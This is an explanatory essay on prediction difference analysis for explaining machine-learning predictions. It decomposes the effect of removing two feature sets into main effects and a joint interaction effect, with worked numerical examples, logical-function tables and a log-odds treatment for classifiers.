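# Measuring interactions between input features by removing them: the two-point decomposition of model predictions

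## What removing a feature measures, and what a single score hides

Prediction difference analysis (PredDiff) explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It removes part of the input, fills the gap with plausible alternatives, and records how far the output moves, usually giving one score for each part. Consider a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and classifies "That was not bad" as positive. Without "not", the sentence becomes "That was bad" and the classification turns negative, so "not" scores as evidence for the positive classification. If the likely replacements for "bad" are words such as "good" or "fun", removing "bad" also turns the classification negative, so "bad" scores as evidence for the positive classification too. Both scores are correct, but they don't show that the model combines the two words. We can measure that combination by removing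 the words separately and then together.

### Models, features and removal

Here, a model is a function f that turns an input into a number, such as a price, a risk of death or the probability that a photograph shows a heron. A feature is one component of the input, such as a patient's age, a pixel or a word. A single pixel rarely means much, so it often makes sense to group features into a feature set, such as an image region or a phrase, and remove them together. In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) write Y and Z for the two feature sets under study and X for all other features. Capital letters stand for features whose values are not fixed, and lowercase letters stand for their values in the given input.

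Attribution means giving each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes attribution from causal analysis. A high score for blood pressure in a mortality model reflects how the model uses the reading. Inferring from that score whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would help requires extra assumptions about how the data arose.

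Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature. For example, a network built to take 79 numbers cannot run on 78. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods, including PredDiff, that simulate removal instead. The methods differ in how they simulate it, which output they measure (such as the prediction or the model's error), and how they turn the changes into scores. The rule that supplies the replacement values is called the imputer. It may ignore the remaining features (a marginal imputer) or draw values likely to occur alongside them (a conditional imputer), and this choice can change the scores considerably.

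### The relevance of a feature set

For a model with a numerical output, Blücher and colleagues define the relevance of Y as the original prediction minus the average prediction when Y varies and the rest stays put:

relevance of Y = f(x, y) − average of f(x, Y), with Y drawn given x

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares as f(x, y) = 2x + 3y, where x is the distance in kilometres and y is the number of suitcases. It predicts a fare of 16 for a five-kilometre trip with two suitcases. If half of all five-kilometre trips carry no suitcase, a quarter carry one and a quarter carry two, the average prediction for a five-kilometre trip is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 13 + 0.25 × 16 = 12.25. The relevance of the luggage is 16 − 12.25 = 3.75.

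Multiplying the coefficient, 3, by the difference between the observed and expected values, 2 − 0.75, gives the same number. This holds for any single feature of a linear model. A feature's relevance is therefore always relative to its expected value under the imputer. A trip with one suitcase gets a relevance of only 0.75, although the price per suitcase has not changed, and a trip with none gets −2.25, because having no suitcases makes the fare lower than average.

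Occlusion takes less computation than PredDiff because it uses one fixed replacement instead of averaging over several. In the taxi example, replacing the feature with zero suitcases gives a score of 6, one suitcase gives 3, and two give 0. PredDiff's 3.75 is the weighted average of those three scores. Blücher and colleagues therefore treat occlusion as the one-sample version of PredDiff, and they warn that PredDiff's probabilistic foundations do not cover occlusion and that occlusion's scores may be unreliable. Calling it a one-sample version arguably overstates the similarity, because a fixed replacement such as a grey square pasted over a photograph is not a random draw from what might have been there.

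Papers differ in what they call "occlusion". *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces occlusion to work by Zeiler and Fergus on image networks in 2014, and also uses the word for the earlier method from which PredDiff descends. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes occlusion, which uses a fixed baseline, from PredDiff, which uses a conditional distribution. The second usage is more helpful because this difference affects the scores.

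### From single features to patches and words

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis for classifiers in 2008. They considered three ways to make a feature unknown, according to *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017). The first was to mark the value as missing, which few classifiers allow. The second was to retrain the classifier without the feature, which is infeasible for a large network that takes thousands of pixels as input. They chose the third, which was to average the prediction over the feature's possible values. To keep the computation practical, they assumed that each feature was independent of the others and removed one feature at a time.

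Neither simplification suits images. A pixel depends heavily on its neighbours, and a network should cope with losing a single pixel (though Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that even this had a measurable effect). They therefore removed square patches, typically ten pixels wide, and drew the replacements from a distribution that depended on a slightly larger surrounding patch. With this method, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings. The method was slow. With ten replacement samples per patch, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

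Deleting a word can make a text ungrammatical, which can change the prediction regardless of the word's meaning. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment model that classifies ungrammatical input as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would lower the model's prediction, but deleting a word with no sentiment would lower it just as much. They instead used a language model to generate replacements that fit the context, such as "classic" or "failure".

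Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, published the same idea some months later as input marginalization, the name now often used for it. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a meaningless padding symbol lowers the score to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" barely changes the score, to 0.977. Replacing it with "not" would lower the score to 0.457, but the language model gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the average. Kim and colleagues' formula for removing two words at once gives the total change for the pair, but not how much of it comes from either word alone.

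### Interaction in the model, correlation in the data

Two feature sets interact in a model when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, the model f is additive in them, meaning it can be written as one function of x and y plus another function of x and z. In the model y + z, raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1, but in the model yz it adds 1 when z is 1 and nothing when z is 0.

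Correlation, unlike interaction, describes which values of y and z occur together in the data, and it does not depend on any model. Age and retirement status are strongly correlated, but a model can still simply add their effects. A model can also multiply two features that are unrelated in the data.

Relevance scores can easily mix the two up. Suppose y and z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is y = z = 1. The table gives the relevances for both models, first with y and z independent, then with them always equal. When only one feature is missing, its replacement is conditioned on the other's value.

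| Model | Data | Relevance of Y | Relevance of Z | Relevance of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + z | independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| yz | independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| y + z | always equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| yz | always equal | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With independent data, the single scores do not distinguish the additive model, y + z, from the multiplicative model, yz. Distinguishing them requires removing both features together. The sum of the single scores equals the score for removing both in y + z, but exceeds it in yz.

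Such a mismatch can occur without any interaction. In the third row, the model is purely additive, yet the single scores add up to 0 while the joint removal gives 1. Because y and z are always equal, the imputer recovers y exactly from z, so removing y alone does not change the prediction. A measure of interaction has to avoid this, for example by drawing the replacement for Y independently of z. Both single scores in the third row then become 1/2, and the mismatch disappears.

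Blücher and colleagues found the same behaviour in an experiment with correlated features, where the relevances tended to zero as the correlation became perfect. They regard this as an advantage of PredDiff, because a nonzero score must then come from the model and not from the dependence between features. That seems right, but a score of zero can mean either that the model ignores a feature or that another feature duplicates it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

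Interaction can also make single scores count the same effect twice. Take the model yz again, now with independent features that average zero, and the input y = 3, z = 2. Removing either feature lowers the prediction from 6 to an average of 0, so each gets a relevance of 6, and the two relevances sum to 12 although the prediction is only 6. Blücher and colleagues discuss products of this kind and don't consider the equal scores an error, since the effect belongs to the combination and cannot be simply divided between its parts.

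*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) examines a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives a two-year-old boy in second class a survival probability of 0.964. To explain this prediction, the paper starts from the average prediction and fixes the boy's features one after another. Being male lowers the probability by 19 percentage points. If class comes next and age last, second class lowers it by 6.6 points and age raises it by 81.2. In the opposite order, age adds 26.6 points and second class adds 48. The total is the same in both orders, but the contribution of second class changes from negative to positive. Most second-class passengers were adults, so second class does little for the boy's predicted chances until his age is also fixed. A single score for second class must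 therefore either use one order or combine several.

### The Shapley value

The best-known objection to removing features one at a time comes from *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), and Kononenko had helped to invent the method. The objection uses the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of the two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both values score zero, as though neither affected the result.

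Their alternative was the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. With both values hidden, the expected result of the OR is 3/4. Whichever value is revealed first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Each value comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 1/8. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual and the average prediction, and the Shapley value is the only rule that guarantees this while also treating interchangeable features alike, giving zero to features that never matter, and adding the scores when two games are added. An exact calculation needs the expected prediction for every subset of the features, which Sarpong and Commey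 consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The Shapley value is also still a single score per feature. The additive model 1/2 + y/4 + z/4 also predicts 1 for this input and 3/4 on average, and it also gives each feature 1/8, so the Shapley values do not show that the features interact in the OR but not in the additive model.

Blücher and colleagues, in a 2022 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered the objection differently. They kept the two zeros and added a third number, the joint effect, for the change that appears only when both values are missing. In the OR example, the joint effect is the full 1/4. They also had larger uses in mind, such as a model that takes two protein sequences and predicts whether the proteins bind. A list of important positions in each sequence would help a biologist somewhat, but describing the binding site requires knowing which positions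 in one protein go with which positions in the other, so the scores have to be for pairs of positions.

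## Splitting a prediction difference into two main effects and a joint effect

Calculating a joint effect takes four predictions: one for the intact input, one without Y, one without Z, and one without either. For the model f = 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ, where Y and Z vary independently and each averages zero, the prediction for the intact input y = 1, z = 2 is 2 + 6 + 8 = 16. Without Y, the average prediction is 6, because the terms containing Y average to zero. Without Z it is 2, and without both it is 0.

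| | Z observed | Z removed |
|---|---|---|
| Y observed | 16 | 2 |
| Y removed | 6 | 0 |

Removing Y lowers the prediction by 10 and removing Z lowers it by 14, but removing both lowers it by only 16. The joint effect is the combined drop minus the two separate drops, 16 − 10 − 14 = −8.

Blücher and colleagues derive this subtraction from a decomposition of the model itself, rather than simply defining it as the measure of interaction. The derivation lets us prove when the joint effect must be zero, and it reveals a choice that is not visible in the subtraction. It applies to numerical outputs such as prices. For classifiers, where relevance is a difference of logarithms, the imputer must satisfy a further condition.

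### Expanding the model around the input

We hold the remaining features at their observed values x, let Y and Z vary, and want to write f(x, Y, Z) as the sum of a constant, a function of Y, a function of Z, and a function of both. There are infinitely many ways to do this, because we can add any function of Y to the Y term and subtract it from the YZ term. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives general formulas for such decompositions, which have one term for every subset of the variables, or 2^d terms for d variables.

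Blücher and colleagues use the anchored expansion, which measures every change from one chosen input, the anchor point. Their anchor point is the sample (x, y, z), meaning the input whose prediction they want to explain. The four terms are:

constant = f(x, y, z)

Y term = f(x, Y, z) − f(x, y, z)

Z term = f(x, y, Z) − f(x, y, z)

YZ term = f(x, Y, Z) − constant − Y term − Z term

The Y term is the change in the prediction when Y moves from its observed value and Z stays fixed. The YZ term is the prediction with both sets changed, minus the two predictions with only one set changed, plus the original prediction. In the example, the terms are 16, 10(Y − 1), 7(Z − 2) and 4(Y − 1)(Z − 2), which add up to 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ.

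Written this way, each term is visibly zero when one of its variables is at the anchor. The Y term is zero at Y = 1, and the YZ term is zero if either Y = 1 or Z = 2. The same is true for any model. If we put Y = y into the general YZ term, f(x, y, Z) and f(x, y, z) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The YZ term should contain only what happens when both sets move, and if Y has not moved, the Z term already accounts for the whole change.

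Mathematicians call this the annihilation property, and only one decomposition has it. If four terms add up to f and have this property, setting both variables to their anchor values eliminates every term except the constant, which must therefore equal f(x, y, z). Setting only Z to its anchor value leaves the constant and the Y term, so the Y term must equal f(x, Y, z) − f(x, y, z). The same argument determines the Z term, and the YZ term must be the remainder.

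Because the anchored expansion is unique, it has no YZ interaction term whenever the function can be written without one. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) states the general result for functions of any number of variables.

### From terms to effects

The expansion describes the model at every value of Y and Z. To turn it into scores for one prediction, we calculate the relevance of each term, which is its value at the sample minus its average over the imputer's replacements. The constant never changes, so its relevance is zero. The other three terms are zero at the sample, so their relevance is minus their average:

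main effect of Y = f(x, y, z) − average of f(x, Y, z)

main effect of Z = f(x, y, z) − average of f(x, y, Z)

joint effect = average of f(x, Y, z) + average of f(x, y, Z) − average of f(x, Y, Z) − f(x, y, z)

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the three effects add up to the relevance of removing both sets:

f(x, y, z) − average of f(x, Y, Z) = main effect of Y + main effect of Z + joint effect

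Blücher and colleagues call this identity interaction completeness. In the example, 16 = 10 + 14 − 8. The identity always holds because the joint effect is defined as the remainder, so it is not evidence that the split is good. The argument for the split depends on the properties of the YZ term.

The term "main effect" can also mislead, because the decomposition separates the effect of Y only from that of Z. The features in X keep their observed values throughout, so any interaction between Y and a feature in X counts towards the main effect of Y. For example, in the model XY + Z, Y and Z have no joint effect, and the main effect of Y is x times the difference between y and its average.

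The imputer draws Y and Z given x alone in all of these averages, so when it replaces Y to compute Y's main effect, it ignores z even though z is still in the input. Suppose Y is a person's age and Z is whether they are retired. The main effect of age for a pensioner then includes predictions for retired twenty-year-olds. Ordinary PredDiff relevance for age also conditions on retirement, so the ages drawn are mostly older. The two scores agree if Y and Z are independent given x, but can otherwise differ a lot.

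### Raw and shielded effects

The joint effect is negative even though the product has a positive coefficient, because the two main effects count the product twice. At the input y = 1, z = 2, the product 4YZ adds 8 to the prediction, and it averages zero when either feature is missing. Removing Y therefore lowers the prediction by the 2 from the term 2Y and the 8 from the product. Removing Z lowers it by the 6 from the term 3Z and the same 8. The joint effect of −8 corrects for the double counting.

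We can also measure each main effect when the other feature is already missing. In the table of four predictions, removing Y then lowers the prediction from 2 to 0, and removing Z lowers it from 6 to 0. These main effects leave out the product, so the joint effect has to add it. Blücher and colleagues call this second set of effects shielded, because removing the other feature shields each main effect from the interaction, and they call the original effects raw.

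| | Main effect of Y | Main effect of Z | Joint effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 14 | −8 | 16 |
| Shielded | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |

To convert the raw main effects into shielded ones, we add the raw joint effect, −8, to each, which gives 10 − 8 = 2 and 14 − 8 = 6. This counts the joint effect twice, but the total contains it only once, so we subtract it once to keep the total the same. The shielded joint effect is therefore 8, the raw one with its sign reversed.

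Both versions are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from blood pressure and age. The raw effect of blood pressure is how much the prediction depends on it when the model also has the patient's age, while the shielded effect is what blood pressure adds when the age is unknown. With a factorising imputer, the shielded effect of Y is the main effect of Y in a smaller model that has averaged over Z.

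*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* makes a similar distinction between full effects, measured with all other features present, and pure effects, measured with all of them absent. If the model has only two features, these are the raw and shielded main effects, respectively, and the Shapley value is halfway between them (6 for Y and 10 for Z in the example). In a larger model, the terms no longer match exactly, because Y's shielded effect is measured with only Z removed, while its pure effect is measured with X removed as well.

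The choice can matter a lot in practice. In *How do features act in an individual prediction*, Oh (2026) examines a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, where Y is whether the person smokes and Z is everything else about them. Oh calculates the effect of smoking in context, which corresponds to the raw main effect, and its standalone effect, which corresponds to the shielded one. The difference between these two effects is the shielded joint effect.

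This difference averaged +$7,198 for seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and −$8,804 for smokers below 30. The standalone effect averages over people of every weight, so it understates smoking's effect on predicted charges in the first group and overstates it in the second. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left their other features unchanged. The resulting changes in predictions correlated closely with the in-context effects (r = 0.96).

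### When the joint effect is zero

A measure of interaction should be zero if the model does not combine the two feature sets. For a numerical output, such a model is additive in Y and Z, so we can write f(X, Y, Z) = h(X, Y) + g(X, Z). Put this into the YZ term:

[h(x, Y) + g(x, Z)] − [h(x, Y) + g(x, z)] − [h(x, y) + g(x, Z)] + [h(x, y) + g(x, z)] = 0

Each piece appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the YZ term is zero for every pair of replacement values. Its average is therefore zero however likely each pair is. This holds even if the imputer draws Y and Z so that they are correlated or always equal, so a factorising imputer is not necessary.

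The proof requires all the averages to come from the same distribution of Y and Z given x. The average of h(x, Y) is then the same whether we remove Y alone or both sets, so the two terms cancel. A simple way to ensure this is to draw one list of replacement pairs and use it for all three removals. Blücher and colleagues recommend this for numerical outputs, partly because it also reduces sampling noise.

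Now suppose that we draw the replacement for Y given both x and z, and the replacement for Z given both x and y. This is what a conditional imputer would normally do when only one set is missing. The joint effect of the same additive model becomes:

[average of h(x, Y) given x and z − average of h(x, Y) given x] + [average of g(x, Z) given x and y − average of g(x, Z) given x]

These leftovers come from the dependence between Y and Z in the data, and they explain the mismatch in the earlier example, where the model is y + z and the two features are always equal. Each bracket in that example is 1/2, so the joint effect is 1 even though the model only adds. The leftovers disappear if we draw the replacements independently of the other feature's observed value, even if the imputer only draws the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

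The drawback is that computing the main effects then requires the model's prediction for Y = 0 and Z = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. This is harmless for a known formula, but a trained network's predictions may be erratic on such an off-manifold input. Blücher and colleagues regard using such inputs as inevitable when features are strongly correlated. The example supports their view, because if Y and Z are always equal, the models Y + Z and 2YZ make identical predictions (0 or 2) on all the data. Determining whether a model adds the features or multiplies them therefore requires an input from outside the data.

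A joint effect of zero does not prove that the model is additive. For example, the earlier model f = 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ multiplies Y by Z, but its joint effect is 0 at y = 0 and z = 2. The prediction there is 6 with or without Y, and it averages 0 without Z, whether or not we also remove Y. The main effects of Y and Z are therefore 0 and 6, which add up to the full prediction difference. For individual replacement values Y and Z, the joint effect is 4Y(Z − 2), which is positive for some replacements and negative for others, and these cancel on average. Oh therefore also reports the average size of the interaction regardless of its sign, which reveals such cancellation.

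The sign of a joint effect also needs care, because it depends on the input as well as the model's coefficient. With independent features, the shielded joint effect of the product 4YZ is 4 times (y − average of Y) times (z − average of Z). It is +8 at y = 1, z = 2 and −8 at y = −1, z = 2, where Y is below its average and Z is above.

### OR, AND and XOR

Logical functions of two binary inputs are the smallest models in which inputs can interact, and the argument over how PredDiff treats interactions began with one of them, OR. Two others are Y AND Z, which equals 1 if both inputs are 1, and Y XOR Z ("exclusive or"), which equals 1 if exactly one input is 1. Suppose all four combinations of inputs are equally likely. Each cell of the table lists the raw main effect of Y, the raw main effect of Z and the raw joint effect, in units of 1/4. Blücher and colleagues calculated these values.

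| Input (y, z) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, −1 | −2, −2, +1 | −2, −2, +2 |
| (0, 1) | −2, 0, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0, −2, +1 | +2, 0, −1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| (1, 1) | +2, +2, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | −2, −2, +2 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko base their objection on OR at (1, 1), whose entry has two zeros and a joint effect. The zeros are correct, because learning one value changes nothing if we already know that the other is 1. Blücher and colleagues think the mistake is to conclude from the zeros that neither value matters, and they offer the joint effect in reply.

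The disagreement is about presentation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own calculation assigns 1/4 to each value alone and −1/4 to their interaction, which are exactly the shielded effects. They then divide the interaction equally between the two values, leaving 1/8 for each, whereas Blücher and colleagues would report it separately. The two scores of 1/8 don't show that either value would have been enough on its own. The zeros show this only when read together with the joint effect.

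That second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the single scores of a model with hundreds of features don't show that two of the zeros belong to a redundant pair. Checking every pair would not always reveal the redundancy either. In an OR of three inputs that are all 1, every main effect and every pairwise joint effect is zero, and the prediction changes only when all three inputs are missing. I think the reply successfully defends the decomposition, but it doesn't justify using PredDiff's single scores to find out which features matter.

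The joint effects in the three columns follow a single pattern. For XOR they are +2, −2, −2 and +2. For OR they are half as large, and for AND they are half as large with the opposite sign. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show the same thing with formulas. Let C be +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal, which is XOR rescaled to average zero. Then:

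Y OR Z = 0.75 + 0.5(Y − 0.5) + 0.5(Z − 0.5) + 0.25C

Y AND Z = 0.25 + 0.5(Y − 0.5) + 0.5(Z − 0.5) − 0.25C

OR and AND thus have the same shielded main effects and opposite joint effects, while XOR has no shielded main effects. Blücher and colleagues find this slightly unintuitive and take it as a warning against guessing the "true" interactions of even simple functions. The reason is that a function of two binary inputs has only four output values, and the constant and the two main effects account for three degrees of freedom. That leaves one number to describe the interaction, so the interaction in every such function must be a multiple of the same pattern.

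The sign of the joint effect therefore does not show which logical rule applies. The raw joint effect is +1/4 for OR at (1, 1), where each value makes the other unnecessary. It is also +1/4 for AND at (1, 0), where the 0 prevents the 1 from having any effect. Oh tested whether this ambiguity matters for trained models, using random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks fitted to functions with known logic. A method based on the feature's own effect and the sign and size of its pairwise interaction could not distinguish the two situations and classified none of these cases correctly. Oh's method also uses the effect of the remaining features without that feature. It correctly identified 74% of the cases in which another feature made the feature unnecessary and 76% of those in which another feature prevented it from having any effect.

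The table suggests the same remedy, since the main effects and the joint effect together distinguish the three rules, at least for inputs as simple as these. No combination of three effects in one column appears in another. For example, OR at (1, 1) has the effects 0, 0 and +1, whereas AND at (1, 0) has 0, −2 and +1.

### Moving the anchor

We can anchor the expansion at points other than the sample. For f = 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ, we can explain the prediction at y = 1, z = 2 using any anchor point (a, b), where a is a value of Y and b is a value of Z. The main effect of Y is then 2 + 4b, the main effect of Z is 6 + 8a, and the joint effect is 8 − 8a − 4b.

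| Anchor point | Main effect of Y | Main effect of Z | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the sample | 10 | 14 | −8 |
| (0.5, 1) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the average input | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 16 |

Every row adds up to 16, but the anchor changes how that total is divided among the columns. With the anchor at (0.5, 1), the joint effect disappears and the main effects equal the Shapley values. With the anchor at (−1, 0), the main effects cancel and the joint effect accounts for the whole prediction. Lengerich and colleagues illustrate the same freedom with Y + Z + YZ, which can be rewritten as (Y + 1)(Z + 1) − 1, with no separate terms for Y and Z. The size of a joint effect therefore means little unless we know the anchor.

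The no-interaction property does not help us choose an anchor point, because a model that is additive in Y and Z has a YZ term of zero for every anchor point.

Blücher and colleagues demonstrate the shift with a similar product and argue that the sample is the only consistent anchor for PredDiff. Their best argument is that the main effect of Y then equals the ordinary relevance of Y whenever Y and Z are independent given x. With any other anchor, adding the analysis of interactions would change the scores that PredDiff already gives to single feature sets. This argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to keep those scores, but it gives no independent reason to prefer them.

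They also argue that another anchor would require predictions for unrealistic inputs, because that anchor combines the observed y with a value of Z from elsewhere. That is true, but anchoring at the sample only reduces the problem. The main effect of Y still combines the observed z with replacement values of Y that may not fit z, as with the retired twenty-year-olds.

Their remaining argument, that no other point stands out, is the weakest, because many models have an obvious default input, such as an empty shopping basket or a patient with normal test results. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017), a mathematical study of functions with many inputs, describes a default input value as a natural anchor. Someone who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk differs from a healthy person's might reasonably anchor the expansion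 at the healthy values.

Gunzburger and Labovsky, in *An Efficient and Accurate Numerical Method for High-Dimensional Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, warn that the accuracy of an approximation based on an anchored expansion depends on the anchor, and that a good anchor is hard to choose in advance. They want to approximate a function with little computation, and a poor anchor makes that approximation inaccurate. The two-set decomposition keeps all four terms and is exact for any anchor, so a different anchor changes how we divide the prediction difference but introduces no error.

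Lengerich and colleagues recommend replacing anchors with the functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), which requires each term to average to zero over the data and gives the interaction only the variation that the main effects cannot explain. This removes the arbitrary anchor but makes the result depend on the data distribution, which we have to estimate. Blücher and colleagues rejected the method because it requires too much computation, since it replaces single predictions with averages over many features. They also considered it difficult to apply when features are correlated.

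For two sets of independent features, with everything else held fixed, the functional ANOVA terms at the sample are the shielded effects. These use the same four average predictions as the raw effects, so computation is not a serious obstacle. We get the same terms by drawing the anchor at random from the imputer and averaging the results. Choosing between the sample as anchor and functional ANOVA is therefore a choice between raw and shielded effects, and we can convert one into the other without running the model again. With correlated features, the two approaches can differ by more than this conversion, because the functional ANOVA terms then depend on how Y and Z vary together.

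## The no-interaction property for classifiers and factorising imputers

For a numerical output such as a price, two feature sets do not interact if the model adds their effects. This definition does not suit classifiers, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a class rather than adding to its probability. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it. The odds of disease are 1 to 4 before testing, and each positive result from an independent test multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one, two and three positive tests, the odds are 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1, so the probability of disease rises from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. The third test is as informative as the first, but it raises the probability by less than half as much, because the probability is already 0.8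 and cannot exceed 1. If we measured the tests' effects as changes in probability, we would conclude that the tests interact.

Blücher and colleagues therefore measure relevance in classifiers with logarithms, which turn products into sums. They claim that with a factorising imputer, the joint effect is then zero for every classifier that treats the two feature sets as independent evidence. The clinic's tests are a counterexample to this no-interaction property, which they use to support their account of the joint effect in classifiers. For numerical outputs, they derive the joint effect from a decomposition of the model, but for classifiers they only postulate that the same split holds.

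### Relevance as a difference of logarithms

For a classifier, f(x, y, z) is the probability that the model gives to one class, c. The log-difference relevance of Y is:

relevance of Y = log₂ f(x, y, z) − log₂ (average of f(x, Y, z))

Relevance is measured in bits, so Y has a relevance of one bit if removing it halves the probability of the class. Blücher and colleagues interpret relevance as the information that Y conveys about the class. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they replace every probability p with (pM + 1)/(M + K) before taking logarithms, where M is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With 1,000 examples and two classes, a probability of zero becomes 1/1002.

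The joint effect is still the relevance of removing both sets minus the two main effects. Because differences of logarithms are logarithms of ratios, it simplifies to:

joint effect = log₂ [(average without Y × average without Z) / (original prediction × average without both)]

It is zero if removing Y divides the prediction by the same factor whether or not Z is already missing.

The information interpretation requires the model's outputs to be true probabilities. If f(x, y) is the true probability of the class given x and y, and the imputer draws Y from its true distribution given x, then the average prediction is p(c|x), the probability of the class for someone who does not know Y. In the 2021 version of their paper, Blücher and colleagues state that this holds only for a well-calibrated classifier. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability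 of 70% belong to the class. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. If 20% of the clinic's patients have the disease, a model that gives every patient a 20% probability is calibrated but ignores the tests.

Blücher and colleagues calibrate their image classifier with temperature scaling, which divides the network's final scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the classes. We normally choose the temperature on intact inputs, so it may not suit inputs with features removed. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured calibration after replacing features with fixed values or blurring them. Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error in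 seven of eight tests on tabular data but reduced it in six of eight tests on images.

To correct this, they fit a separate temperature for each level of removal, which reduced the largest error in all 16 tests. PredDiff's replacements are usually more realistic than a blur, so the problem may be smaller for PredDiff. The correction is also hard to combine with the two-set decomposition, because removing both sets could require a different temperature from removing one, and the four predictions would then no longer come from the same model.

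### What counts as a non-interacting classifier

Blücher and colleagues define a classifier in which Y and Z do not interact by the condition:

p(Y, Z|c, x) = p(Y|c, x) p(Z|c, x)

Within every class, Y must give no further information about Z once we know the remaining features. The clinic's tests satisfy this condition by construction. Among patients with the disease, a positive first test does not make a positive second test more likely, and the same is true among patients without it.

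The definition generalises one from Jakulin and Bratko's *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, which gives the example of two uncertain measurements of the same thing. The measurements are correlated only because both reflect the true value, so the correlation disappears once we know that value. Features that do not interact in this sense are therefore usually correlated. In the clinic, 32% of all patients test positive on the second test, compared with 50% of those who test positive on the first, because patients with a positive first test are more likely to have the disease.

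### The two leftover terms

We can now calculate the joint effect of a non-interacting classifier. Suppose first that its probabilities are correct and that the imputer draws Y and Z from their true joint distribution given x. By Bayes' rule, the prediction is:

f(x, y, z) = p(c|x) p(y|c, x) p(z|c, x) / p(y, z|x)

The numerator is a product of separate factors for y and z. The denominator is the probability of seeing y and z together among inputs of all classes, which does not factor if y and z are correlated. Jakulin and Bratko's formula for the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class, has the same joint denominator.

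To remove Y, we average this expression over Y given x. The denominator p(Y, z|x) equals p(z|x) p(Y|x, z), so we can move everything that does not contain Y outside the average:

average without Y = p(c|x, z) × A, where A is the average of p(Y|x)/p(Y|x, z) within class c

Removing Z gives p(c|x, y) × B in the same way, where B is the average of p(Z|x)/p(Z|x, y) within class c. Removing both leaves p(c|x). Putting these into the formula for the joint effect and cancelling gives:

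joint effect = log₂ [p(y, z|x) / (p(y|x) p(z|x))] + log₂ (A × B)

The first term, the local conditional mutual information, compares how often y and z occur together with how often they would if they were independent. In the clinic, 16% of patients test positive twice. If the tests were independent, 0.32 × 0.32 = 10.24% would, so the local mutual information is log₂(0.16/0.1024) = 0.64 bits. The conditioning term, log₂(A × B), arises because the imputer replaces Y without using z, and Z without using y. A and B are both 0.784 here, so this term is −0.70 bits. The two terms sum to a joint effect of −0.06 bits, even though the classifier has no interaction by definition.

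We could eliminate the conditioning term by drawing Y given both x and z, and Z given both x and y. A and B are then 1, and the joint effect equals the local mutual information. In the clinic, this fully conditional removal gives predictions of 0.5 when either test is removed and 0.2 when both are, so the joint effect is log₂[(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.64 bits. (The paper's appendix gives the opposite sign because it subtracts in the reverse order.) For a patient with one positive and one negative result, the joint effect is −0.44 bits, since that combination is rarer than it would be under independence. The average over all patients is only 0.05 bits, so a small overall correlation can produce a large joint effect for an individual patient.

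This kind of removal also mixes correlation with real interaction. For a classifier with correct probabilities, the average of the fully conditional joint effect over the data is the negative of what Jakulin and Bratko call interaction information. Interaction information is the information two features give about the class together, minus the sum of what they give separately. It is positive when the features complement each other and negative when they are redundant.

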